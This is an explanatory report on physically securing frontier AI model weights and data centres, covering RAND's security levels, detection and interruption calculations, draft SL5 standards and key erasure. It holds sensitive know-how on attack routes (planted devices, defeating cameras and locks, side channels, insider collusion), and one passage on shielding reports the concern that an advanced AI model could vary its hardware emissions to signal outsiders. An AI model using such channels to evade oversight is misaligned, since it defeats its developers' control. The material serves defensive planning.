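# Physical security requirements for frontier model weights and data centres

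## What is protected and how physical protection is measured

Physical security for frontier AI covers the barriers, alarms, guards and police arrangements that keep intruders away from the machines that run the most capable AI models. Its main purpose is to protect the file that holds a model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that developers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Most writing on stealing weights concerns hacking, but someone who gets into the building that houses the hardware may be able to carry it off, or leave behind a device that copies the file later.

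Governments have written few physical security rules for AI sites. Nuclear regulators, intelligence agencies and power companies have dealt with intruders for much longer, and have had to decide how long a wall should delay an intruder, who should respond to an alarm, and what the responders may do when they arrive. The calculations used to measure physical protection also come from the nuclear field.

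### Weights and where they sit

The research organisation RAND (2024) singled out weights among a developer's secrets because everything expensive about making a model goes into them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs. According to RAND, the thief needs only computing power to run the model, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model's architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights. The thief need not keep the developer's filters or monitoring. These prices are for models from 2023, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a stolen one matters more here than the exact figures. RAND also grades protection from SL1, against amateurs, to SL5, against the top-priority operations of the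 most capable states.

Usable copies of the same weights exist in several places. When a model is answering users, its weights sit in the memory of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic, and a large model usually needs several of them. That copy disappears when the power goes off. The accelerators load the weights from a file on storage servers. Training runs add checkpoints, which are snapshots saved so that engineers don't lose weeks of work in a crash, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Backups may sit in another building. If a developer hardens one data hall but keeps a backup in an ordinary office, the weights are only as secure as that office.

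Frontier weights take up terabytes. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, written by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, counts this size as an advantage for the defender. Nobody can memorise the file or read it out over the telephone, as an engineer could with an algorithm, and it is hard to move out unnoticed. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so a hidden connection that carries 100 megabits a second needs about 22 hours to move it, which gives network staff time to notice. The advantage mostly disappears against a burglar, because a single commercial drive holds several terabytes and fits in a coat pocket.

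Encryption protects against the simplest version of that burglary, since a stolen drive of encrypted weights is useless without the key. It does less against an intruder who reaches a running machine. Accelerators cannot compute on encrypted weights at any practical speed, so the system must decrypt them internally and have access to the keys. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich describe side-channel attacks, in which an attacker measures the electromagnetic emissions or power use of hardware to infer secrets such as encryption keys. Based partly on interviews with experts, they judge today's AI hardware "likely poorly defended" against these attacks, and they add that the chips' proprietary designs make independent study difficult. An attacker can also get in through tampered cables, cooling or power equipment. Some designs use key erasure, which destroys the keys in response to tampering or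 an alarm, but this works only if the tampering is detected.

### Three intrusions, and when to stop each

Intruders may force their way in to steal the weights, sneak in to plant a device, or attack to destroy the machines. Guards can aim for denial, which means stopping intruders from reaching the target, or containment, which means stopping them from leaving with it.

The National Nuclear Security Administration is the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons material. Its training slides for research reactors, *Response Forces and Protective Strategy* (2025), set out denial as the plan against sabotage and containment as the plan against theft. The plans differ because the two kinds of attacker succeed at different points. A saboteur succeeds once he has had the access, tools and time to finish the job, so stopping him on the way out achieves nothing. A thief doesn't succeed until the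 material crosses the site boundary, so guards can still cover the exits while police close the roads. If he gets through anyway, the fallback is to "locate and recover" what he took.

Forced theft of weights fits this scheme only in part. If the intruder has to carry out a server or a drive, containment can work as it does for uranium. But unlike uranium, weights can be copied, and an intruder who transmits the file from inside has completed the theft before a cordon can stop him. Recovery is even less effective, because someone may have copied the weights before the drive was recovered, whereas recovering a fuel rod takes it out of the thief's hands. Containment is therefore a reasonable aim against the removal of hardware, provided that the site has closed every electronic route out. A site that cannot be sure it has done so needs denial.

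Defending against a destructive attack also requires denial, though the stakes differ from those of theft. A developer with a good backup elsewhere would lose buildings, chips and months of work but still have the model. However, the backup also gives thieves another copy to target.

Covert entry to plant a device is the hardest of the three for any guard force. The intruder takes nothing that guards could find at the exit, and his part is over once the device is in place. Only denial helps, meaning that guards stop him before he plants it, and that requires an alarm. The *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems for Nuclear Material* (2021), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, defines detection as beginning when a sensor or a person picks up something suspicious and ending only when someone has assessed the alarm and judged it genuine.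 A real alarm that an operator blames on the wind therefore does not count as detection. If no alarm sounds, or if everyone dismisses it, nobody sends the responders, however close they are.

The National Nuclear Security Administration teaches that a protective strategy normally starts from assured detection at the boundary of the protected area, but a competent covert entrant avoids detection there. Any device he leaves behind still has to collect the weights and get them out, and hardware inspection or network monitoring may find it first. This is engineering work, and a quick response force does not make up for its absence.

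### Detect, delay, respond

The usual way to judge whether a site would stop an intruder is to compare how long the intruder needs to finish after being detected with how long a response force needs to arrive. *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Garcia, 2007) gives the textbook treatment. Sensors and people detect the intruder, barriers delay him, and the response force stops him. Guards at every valuable object would make the barriers unnecessary, but few sites can afford that many guards, according to *Access Delay*, a chapter of the book. Garcia gives little credit to deterrence, according to *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013), a trade press interview with her. The IAEA gives it more credit but warns that the absence of attacks on a site does not prove that the site deters attackers.

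The order of the parts matters more than their individual quality, because delay helps the responders only if it comes after the first detection. A wall that takes an hour to cut through gives them no extra time if the first sensor is behind it.

Harold Bennett of Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, turned this into a calculation called the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (*EASI*, Bennett 1977). The method is simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. The user lists the steps of one route to the target and gives each a time and a probability of detection, then compares the time the intruder still needs after each alarm with the response time, which runs from the alarm to the arrival of enough responders to stop him.

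In its simplest form the rule is that an alarm counts only if the delay remaining after it exceeds the response time. The last alarm on the route that passes this test marks the critical detection point. Detection beyond it comes too late. The intruder escapes interruption only if every alarm that counts misses him, so if those alarms have detection probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ, the probability of interruption is

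P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

A hypothetical data centre has three sensors along an intruder's route to the weights. The fence sensor detects him with probability 0.7, when he still needs 9 minutes to reach the weights. The sensor on the building door detects him with probability 0.8, with 6 minutes left, and the sensor on the server hall door with probability 0.9, with 3 minutes left.

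| Response time | Alarms that count | Critical detection point | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Fence, building door | Building door | 1 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.94 |
| 8 minutes | Fence | Fence | 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 |
| 12 minutes | None | None | 0 |

The best sensor on this invented site is on the hall door, but it contributes nothing in any row. If the response takes 12 minutes, the alarm system can only record the burglary, because responders arrive too late to stop it. Real sites face similar gaps. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Offsite Response and Force-on-Force* (2022), a former nuclear plant security manager gives an example in which sabotage is complete 10 minutes after detection, and says a response from outside the site typically takes at least 30 minutes.

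The choice between denial and containment also changes the figures. The table measures delay until the intruder reaches the weights. If no electronic route out exists and he must carry a drive off the site, and if taking the drive and leaving adds 4 minutes, guards have 4 more minutes to respond to each alarm. The figure for an 8-minute response then rises from 0.70 to 0.94, and the figure for a 12-minute response from 0 to 0.70, with the same sensors and guards. This makes containment attractive, but the gain depends on the assumption that no electronic route exists, so that assumption deserves hard scrutiny.

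Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), a classroom exercise with published answers, shows how security upgrades change the probability of interrupting a saboteur who climbs a wall to reach plutonium in a reactor building. With responders 146 seconds away, the probability of interruption is 0.54. Cutting the response time to 90 seconds moves the critical detection point inward to the building's vehicle doors and raises the probability to 0.88. Adding two minutes of delay at the target then raises it to 0.99, and a further upgrade, a vibration sensor on the inner fence, leaves it at 0.99.

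The simple formula would have given about 0.81 for the first of those cases, well above Sandia's 0.54. The full method gives a lower figure because it treats times as uncertain. In the exercise, responders take 146 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 44 seconds, so they sometimes take 200. If every time in the invented data centre varies independently along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of its average (roughly the proportion in Sandia's exercise), the 5-minute case drops from 0.94 to about 0.80. The drop comes from the building door, whose alarm leaves 6 minutes for a 5-minute response. Once times are uncertain, that margin is enough only about two times in three.

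All this describes one route, but an intruder can choose among several. In the IAEA's example, the outer layer has a fence and a gate and the inner layer has two doors and two walls, which makes eight routes. The analyst calculates a result for each route and uses the lowest to describe the site. Theft involves more combinations because the thief may leave by a different route. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a Sandia National Laboratories training course text, puts the number of combined routes at the square of the number of ways in. The course also stresses that analysts must use detection and delay values from their own site, since a calculation with values from elsewhere may look just as precise without describing the site accurately.

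### What the probability of interruption leaves out

The simple formula assumes that an alarm reaches the people who must act on it. EASI corrects for this. *EASI Model*, an appendix to Garcia's book, calculates the probability of an alarm from the probabilities of detection and of communication to the response force. Sandia's exercise sets the probability of communication at 0.97. A single figure like this covers ordinary mishaps, such as a radio call that nobody hears, but it poorly describes an attacker who cuts the line on purpose. The simple formula also multiplies the chances of a miss as though each sensor failed independently, but one power cut or disabled alarm panel could silence all three sensors at the invented site together, which would make the site's 0.94 worthless.

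Insiders do comparable damage. The IAEA distinguishes them by their access, authority and knowledge. An employee with a valid badge can open the hall door without setting off an alarm, so the 0.9 for that door does not apply to him. A guard supervisor can order a colleague to skip a search. Someone who only passes information to outsiders can still tell them which sensor is out of order. Analysts usually write out insider scenarios and test them, because no general detection figure covers someone the system is built to let in. *Stochastic Multi-Path Vulnerability Assessment*, more recent work from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, adds a simplified insider to the model and lets the critical detection point shift from run to run. Its results vary more widely than those of the fixed version and are sensitive both to the insider and to variation in the response force.

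Interruption means only that the responders arrive in time, so Sandia and the IAEA multiply its probability by the probability of neutralisation, which is the chance that the responders defeat the intruders once they meet them. This chance depends on numbers, weapons and training, and the IAEA says the analysis must also take account of legal requirements. In teaching slides on the method, Snell (2014) describes four responders who are certain to arrive in time and who meet seven attackers. Their chance of winning is 0.06, and because their arrival is certain, the effectiveness of the whole system is also 0.06.

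That second figure is much less reliable than the first. Sandia's 2007 course calls its own shortcut, a crude calculation from headcounts, weapons and arrival times, "now-discredited" and uses it only because there is no class time for full simulations and mock attacks. But even a crude estimate shows why it is a mistake to measure only interruption. If the guards of the invented data centre arrived within 5 minutes and faced the odds in Snell's example, the site's 0.94 would fall to about 0.06.

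## RAND's security levels and the risk of forced entry

Guards who could stop a burglar may be useless against soldiers, so a site's owners have to decide which attackers they want to stop. AI developers can state that decision using the scale from SL1 to SL5. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) sorted attackers into five classes, listed the ways they might get at the weights, and asked experts how likely each method was to work. Most of the methods involve hacking or espionage, but the list also includes an armed break-in and a military takeover.

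### Attackers and levels

The team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The breakdown has no category for physical security specialists, though some of the interviewees may have worked in that field.

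Nevo and colleagues identified 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, from the interviews and published sources, and grouped them into nine categories. They kept a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if several experts vouched for unpublicised attacks that had used it, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

The attacker classes run from OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity. An OC1 operation is roughly one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and it also includes insiders, who have less money but already have access. OC4 is 100 people with a year and $10 million, and OC5 is 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion. The top two classes can also draw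 on state resources such as legal cover. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker, so a system at SL3 can probably thwart OC3 attackers. The claim is weaker for an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations.

To assign defences to levels, the team scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. It then placed each defence against a vector at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that vector. The team adjusted these initial levels over several rounds of expert comments.

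### Seven physical routes to the weights

Seven of the vectors are in the category of unauthorised physical access. Each score is an estimate of the chance that a single operation succeeds. A score of 1 means up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting to sensitive machines directly | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
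| Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reaching devices kept elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Evading access control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Breaking into protected hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Takeover by military force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Most of these routes need no violence. Attackers can gain direct access by burglary, by talking their way in or by arriving as cleaners. RAND cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed keyloggers, devices that record what people type, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Portable devices are even easier to use, because an employee plugs them in. Sella Nevo, the lead author, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a $180 USB cable can hide a chip that gives an attacker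 remote control of a computer. He guaranteed that somebody would plug it in if it appeared on a technology company's cable shelf.

Attackers can also target a laptop in an employee's home or hotel room, or probe protected hardware for secrets, for instance by freezing memory chips to recover encryption keys. They can evade access control by attacking the digital locks, cameras and alarms themselves. Hackers once accessed the live feeds of a security camera company's customers, and RAND points out that such access could reveal blind spots or let a burglar switch the cameras off.

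In an armed break-in, a trained team may drug the guards or use violence, and may still hope to go unnoticed. This costs more than quieter methods and is riskier for whoever ordered it, because people with that much training and equipment are easier to trace. RAND gives the example of a Chicago data facility where attackers incapacitated a guard and stole server equipment worth thousands of dollars, in the fourth break-in there in two years.

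Only states and exceptionally large criminal organisations could attempt a military takeover. According to RAND, it would not be very difficult for them, because they train for much harder targets, but it would be enormously costly and would probably provoke retaliation. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, armed soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. The report also cites the military attack on a nuclear power plant in Ukraine, and suggests that AI models could become similar targets if they become strategically important enough.

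### How far to trust the scores

Nevo and colleagues asked the experts to rate attacks on an average technology company with SL1 protections, not a hardened site, and to assume a specific further defence only where the attack consists of defeating it. An attack also counted as a success if it only brought the attacker closer to the weights. The score of 4 for an OC5 armed break-in therefore does not mean that such a team has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of leaving with a frontier model.

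Each score also combines the attacker's ability with their willingness to go ahead, given the expense and risks. The 2 for a military takeover at OC5 probably reflects mostly reluctance, since an army could overrun an average technology company almost every time. It is therefore not evidence that a developer's building would withstand an assault. Reluctance can disappear in a war, or if a model becomes valuable enough.

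The lowest score, 1, also covers any chance of success up to 20 per cent, yet Nevo and colleagues treat it as infeasible when they assign defences to levels. If a break-in had a 15 per cent chance of success and five groups tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 per cent. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, but each score describes a single attempt.

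This matters most for the score of 1 that armed break-in receives at OC3, a class that includes well-resourced terrorist organisations as well as criminals. The Chicago thieves took equipment, and nothing suggests that they wanted data, so the case does not refute the score. But it suggests that states are not the only groups that carry out armed raids on data centres. The score may be low partly because criminals who want weights have easier options, such as bribery and extortion, which both score 4 at OC3. Terrorists might not want weights at all. The scores cover only theft, so a developer cannot use them to estimate the likelihood of an attack meant to destroy a site.

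The physical scores also rest on limited expert opinion. Answers varied little on ordinary hacking but widely on physical access, and the experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. The increase in the armed break-in score from 2 for OC4 to 4 for OC5 therefore falls in the areas of weakest agreement. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published figures are what Nevo and colleagues call a conceptual "center of mass".

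The report gives inconsistent counts of the vectors that are feasible for states but probably not for anyone else. The summary gives "about a dozen", a later chapter gives eight, and the scores themselves give nine, four of which are physical. The scores are good enough to rank the vectors roughly and to show that force becomes a serious concern mainly with state attackers, but they are too imprecise to use as probabilities in the previous section's interruption calculations.

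They also almost entirely leave out attacks by the state where a data centre is located. Most of the analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to take the weights in secret. Nevo and colleagues warn that developers will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on their own soil. In the Myanmar case, the soldiers served the country where the data centres stood. Private guards can delay a foreign team until the police arrive, but that plan fails if the attackers are the police or the army.

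### What each level requires of a building

SL1 requires little more than keeping most copies of the weights with a standard cloud provider, whose data centres have guards and other measures against unauthorised entry. At SL2, the weights may be stored only on servers, not laptops, and the data centre must admit only authorised people and log visitors. A standard cloud provider still meets the guarding requirement. The developer's own offices need cameras, alarms and guards, with ID readers at the entrances to secure areas.

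SL3 is the first level with rules about the floor plan. Every path from a public space to the machines must pass through at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints. The developer must provide security itself or hire a high-end firm, and may not leave it to the building's owner. Testers try to get in, and staff search the premises for intruders, for example every hour, and for unauthorised devices, for example every month.

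Searches like these detect intrusions slowly. An intruder who enters at a random moment has half an hour on average before the next hourly search, and a planted device has about 15 days before the next monthly one. In 15 days, a hidden 100-megabit-per-second connection could send about 16 terabytes. Searches can catch what alarms and network monitoring miss, but a site that relied on them alone would often find the device after the weights had been stolen.

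At SL4, guards and electronic systems cover every route to the weights at all times, so that even two people together cannot get in without further approval. The site records each entry in a paper logbook and electronically. No one may bring phones, laptops or USB sticks into or near the protected area, and engineers remove or seal unused ports. The machines may not share a room with untrusted devices or be visible through a window.

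SL4 also helps the guards by requiring hardware that limits how much data can leave the protected area, for example to 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. A full copy would take 20 years at that rate, so an intruder could not send the weights out over the site's own connections. This largely meets the condition for containment, though the intruder could still bring a transmitter.

Only SL5 requires armed guards, with several on duty at all times. Staff regularly inspect every device in the isolated network, such as weekly, for drill holes, planted bugs and replaced cables. They physically remove or disable cameras, speakers and wireless parts. Senior officials and people who handle sensitive material get personal protection, since an attacker may find it easier to threaten an employee than to break down a door.

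At SL5, nobody may work on the system alone, however senior. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo used a simple calculation to show why trust in individuals is not enough. If a developer is 98 per cent sure that each of 50 employees would not steal the weights, and their decisions are independent, the chance that none would steal them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, partly because nobody was known to have built the specialised hardware that would let a model run without ever releasing its weights. Armed guards and supervised access did not require new technology.

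The place of armed guards on the scale is odd, though. Armed break-in scores 2 at OC4, so the rule for assigning defences would put measures against it at SL4, but the guarding at SL4 is designed for one or two people getting in without approval rather than for an armed team. The rule was never strict, so this is not an error, but meeting SL4 does not ensure that a developer could repel a raid. Military takeover scores 2 at OC5, so defences against it belong at SL5. The several armed guards at that level would not hold off an army, but the tamperproof enclosures in one of the two SL5 storage options might still keep soldiers who defeated the guards from reaching the weights.

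The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo and colleagues offer the levels as benchmarks and say they are not a standard. The draft SL5 standard, discussed in the next section, is meant to fill that gap.

RAND's benchmarks omit the numbers most important for planning a response to forced entry. No level specifies how quickly guards must reach an alarm, how long barriers must hold, or how many guards a site needs, although SL5 calls for "multiple" armed guards. The benchmarks mention police only as people to inform. From SL2, developers report severe breaches to law enforcement, and at SL4 employees learn whom to tell about suspected illegitimate access, which may mean the FBI if a senior colleague is involved.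 No level requires an agreement on who would come during a raid, or how fast. A site could therefore meet every physical requirement that RAND spells out and still have a probability of interruption of zero, if its guards were too few to act alone and the police were half an hour away. For further detail at SL5, the report refers developers to the US government's technical specifications for SCIFs, the rooms and buildings accredited for its most closely held intelligence.

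## Two designs for AI facilities meant to withstand states

RAND's description of SL5 covers the attackers a developer should prepare for, but it is not detailed enough to build from. Two proposals from 2026 are more specific. A draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, suits a company whose researchers use the model every day. RAND's design is for a building that runs a finished model with almost no one inside.

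### The draft standard and its attacker

The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out as version 0.1 in March, with advice from about 100 specialists at AI labs, government bodies and data centre firms. The draft has no legal force. NIST, the US standards agency, put it on the agenda of a July workshop, along with a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026).

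Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker in RAND's highest class, OC5, which has 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their main use case is a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab gets more value from using the model internally than from selling access. It cannot lock the weights in a vault, because staff and AI systems need them all day. Besides the weights, the draft covers research secrets, the data going in (which an attacker could poison) and the model's outputs (which a rival could use to train an imitation).

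The threat also determines how many of the building rules apply. A company that fears only the theft of weights and keys may follow fewer of them than one that also fears sabotage or the theft of research ideas. The draft does not specify which rules such a company could skip. Soundproofing is a plausible candidate, because an overheard conversation could reveal an algorithm but not terabytes of weights.

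### From the fence to the rack

The draft divides a site into Red Zones, where protected information may be stored or processed, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. Both can be in the same building. Every machine on the protected network and every desk with access to it must be inside a Red Zone, even if the desk is in an office far from the data centre. The network has no outside connections. Within it, Weight Enclaves hold the machines that work directly with the weights.

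Most of the building rules come from ICD 705, the directive that governs SCIFs. The draft lets each site choose its layers of security outside the Red Zone, which could include a fence, the building's access controls and a controlled area around the zone. Following the logic of the interruption calculation, these layers are meant to detect an intruder before he reaches the Red Zone.

The Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, which matters in a data hall, where a raised floor or false ceiling can hide a crawl space. Ducts, power lines and fire suppression pipes must not leave gaps. The draft allows windows only where safety codes require them, and they must stay shut and block radio signals and light. Sensors cover every entry point on the perimeter, and motion detectors cover the space inside.

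People enter and leave through mantraps, which have interlocking doors, multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person slipping in behind the first. Only staff with top-level clearance under the company's own vetting scheme may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else needs a constant escort with that clearance, and the site logs what they do.

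The two-person rule helps, but less than it might seem. In Nevo's example of 50 employees who are each 98 per cent trustworthy, the chance that at least two would be willing to steal the weights is still about 26 per cent. Those two would have to find each other and arrange to be on duty together, which is a real obstacle, but a state with years to work on it could help them do both.

The escort rule looks hard to apply in an office. The top vetting level is for custodians of the weights, yet every desk on the protected network must be in a Red Zone. Read literally, the draft would require a lab to either clear all its researchers as custodians or have custodians escort the rest all day. A later version will probably need a separate rule for offices without a Weight Enclave.

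The draft requires TEMPEST measures against side-channel attacks. TEMPEST is the US government's name for protection against such leaks. Shielding stops radio signals from leaving the Red Zone, conditioned power supplies hide changes in power use, and all equipment uses wired connections. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, existing data centre standards rarely require enough TEMPEST protection outside classified settings.

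Racks that process protected models in a Weight Enclave have their own shielding. It must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues also give a less familiar reason for this layer, which is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to communicate with someone outside.

Shielding also helps against burglars. An intruder in a shielded room with the doors shut could not use his own transmitter to send the weights out. He would have to carry them out, which gives guards a chance to stop him at the exit.

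Data cables need protection once they leave the Red Zone. All Weight Enclave traffic that crosses the perimeter must run through hardened conduit and alarmed carriers, even if it is encrypted, whereas SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. No company can guard a conduit across a continent, so links between distant sites on the wider protected network must pass through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, in case one device has a flaw. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such links can be safe against a state at all.

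The weights themselves may not travel that way. Hardware caps the data leaving a Weight Enclave, so that copying the weights out would take too long to be worthwhile. The draft sets no figure for the cap, but RAND's example rate for SL4 is 5 per cent of the weights per year, which would allow about 13 kilobits a second for each terabyte of weights. That is about 400 tokens of uncompressed text a second, enough for eight conversations at 50 tokens a second each. This might be enough for a research team but would be too little for a public service.

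Any data above the network cap must leave on encrypted drives, so guards who check for smuggled drives at the exit must let some drives through. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" and leaves the details to the site.

### Why construction must start years ahead

The task force wants a lab to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A hardened data centre takes longer than that to build, so the lab has to build one before it knows whether it will need it. By contrast, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a developer could put in place within six to twelve months.

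Shielding is probably the hardest part to add later. It must enclose the room without gaps, so builders have to treat every cable, pipe and duct that passes through it. AI halls have many such openings because they need so much power and cooling. To shield a finished hall, a company might have to empty it and reroute its services while the chips sat idle. The draft therefore calls for including TEMPEST measures in the construction plans as far as practicable.

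The Security Industry Association, a trade body for security companies, recommends in its *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) that security staff take part even before a developer buys land or signs a lease, partly because a badly chosen site needs expensive compensating measures. Chips also need early planning because engineers must design security features into them before manufacture. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell labs to put those features in contracts while the chip is still being designed.

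Version 0.1 does not settle how much shielding the racks will ultimately need, whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that Red Zones share. A builder needs these answers before starting. A lab that starts now has to guess, and if it guesses too low, it would have to do the retrofit that early construction was supposed to avoid.

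### RAND's data centre with few people inside

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a purpose-built SL5 site for inference (running a trained model to answer questions). Because training happens elsewhere, the building needs fewer functions and people have fewer reasons to enter it.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), by Steve Comer of RAND and consultant William Young, shows how a design team might arrive at such a building. Comer and Young began with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps an AI data centre has to perform, and cut as many steps and features as they could. The resulting design uses custom, non-networked machines running fixed software, tightly limits what may physically enter, and keeps minimal staff on site. They saw "limited upside" in the usual approach of adding controls to a general-purpose data centre.

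RAND's design relies first on partitioning, which divides the system so that an attacker who takes over one part cannot reach the rest. For example, the part that receives a user's question need not have access to the weights. The parts communicate through formally verified protocols, which engineers have mathematically proved to follow their specification. The proof covers only what the specification describes, so it does not protect against someone who opens a machine and attaches a probe.

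Data diodes are links that physically carry data in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other, with no return path. SERDP-ESTCP, a US defence research programme, tested a low-cost version for reading data from protected equipment. An inference site must receive questions and return answers, so it would need a diode for each direction. The outgoing diode stops an attacker from sending commands back through it, but it would carry weights as well as answers. The site must therefore control what reaches that diode and how fast data can leave.

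Fixed software reduces the need for visits. Engineers have no weekly updates to install and no new code to debug, and if the service can tolerate interruptions, they can leave a failed server until the next scheduled visit. The SL5 draft involves more work for staff. It bans interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves, but because research depends on new code, it lets staff bring code in after testing and signing it.

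An almost empty hall is also easier to guard. In a busy hall, motion detectors cannot trigger an alarm every time someone moves, and a dishonest employee with a valid badge looks like any other. If nobody is due inside until Thursday, any movement on Tuesday should trigger an alarm, even if the person has a valid badge. This partly addresses the insider problem, but it does not help during scheduled visits, when the employee has a reason to be there.

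RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. A model cut off from networks cannot search the web or operate external software. Engineers cannot quickly replace it with a better one, and any flaw they find in the fixed software remains until they can arrange a controlled change. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response fits poorly with Comer and Young's choice of a service that tolerates delays and interruptions, since emergency services can tolerate neither.

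RAND's design also protects only the copy of the weights that runs inside the building. It would not reduce the overall risk of theft much unless the developer's training site had protection like that in the SL5 draft.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. It now says developers can build a secure inference data centre with proven technology, which is possible partly because the design gives up so much. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so this is not a description of a working site.

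### Erasing the keys

Key erasure makes the weights unreadable before an intruder who gets past the walls and guards can reach them. The site stores the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key in a small module, which erases the key if it detects tampering.

A typical module wraps the key's memory in a mesh of fine wires. A battery keeps a monitoring circuit running even when someone unplugs the module. If a drill or blade breaks the mesh, the circuit wipes the key. A key is usually 32 bytes long, so wiping it takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting terabytes of weights can take minutes or hours.

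FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels. At Level 3, a module with a removable cover or door must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens it. At Level 4, the protection surrounds the whole module, so cutting in from any side should trigger erasure. A Level 4 module must also shut down or erase its keys if the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range, because attackers use extreme cold and irregular power to defeat the circuits.

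The SL5 draft does not rely on key erasure to protect the weights. It requires tamper protection wherever an accelerator handles unencrypted data, but sites may choose a response other than erasure. It requires Level 3 only for the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings, and erasing their keys would not affect the weights in the racks. RAND's summary of the inference design does not mention key erasure.

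On current hardware, wiping the encryption key leaves the decrypted weights in the accelerators' memory, so the site must also cut their power. Even then, freezing the memory can preserve its contents for a while. According to Thiergart and colleagues, commercial chipmakers don't design against physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary. If tampering with that boundary also triggered erasure, an intruder would find no readable copy outside it.

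Where erasure works, it greatly reduces how quickly guards must arrive to prevent theft. At the invented data centre from the first section, with its sensors of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, responders 12 minutes away always came too late. Suppose that an alarm now erases the keys and cuts the power within seconds. The guards are no closer, but the result depends on which alarms trigger the erasure:

| Trigger for erasure | Probability that it happens before the intruder reaches the weights |
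|---|---|
| Fence, building door or hall door | 0.994 |
| Building door or hall door | 0.98 |
| Hall door only | 0.90 |
| Building door and hall door together | 0.72 |

Guards would still be needed, because erasing the keys does not protect the machines from a saboteur or the staff from an armed gang. An intruder could also plant a device and wait for the company to restore the keys, so guards would have to clear the building and engineers would have to inspect the hardware before restarting it. But if the weights were already unreadable, guards could wait for police without the model being stolen. An employee with permission to be in the hall would not set off these alarms.

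The settings in the table that catch the most intruders also produce the most false alarms. A fence sensor reacts to wind and animals, and real break-ins are so rare that almost every erasure would be a mistake. An attacker could also stop a training run by shaking the fence.

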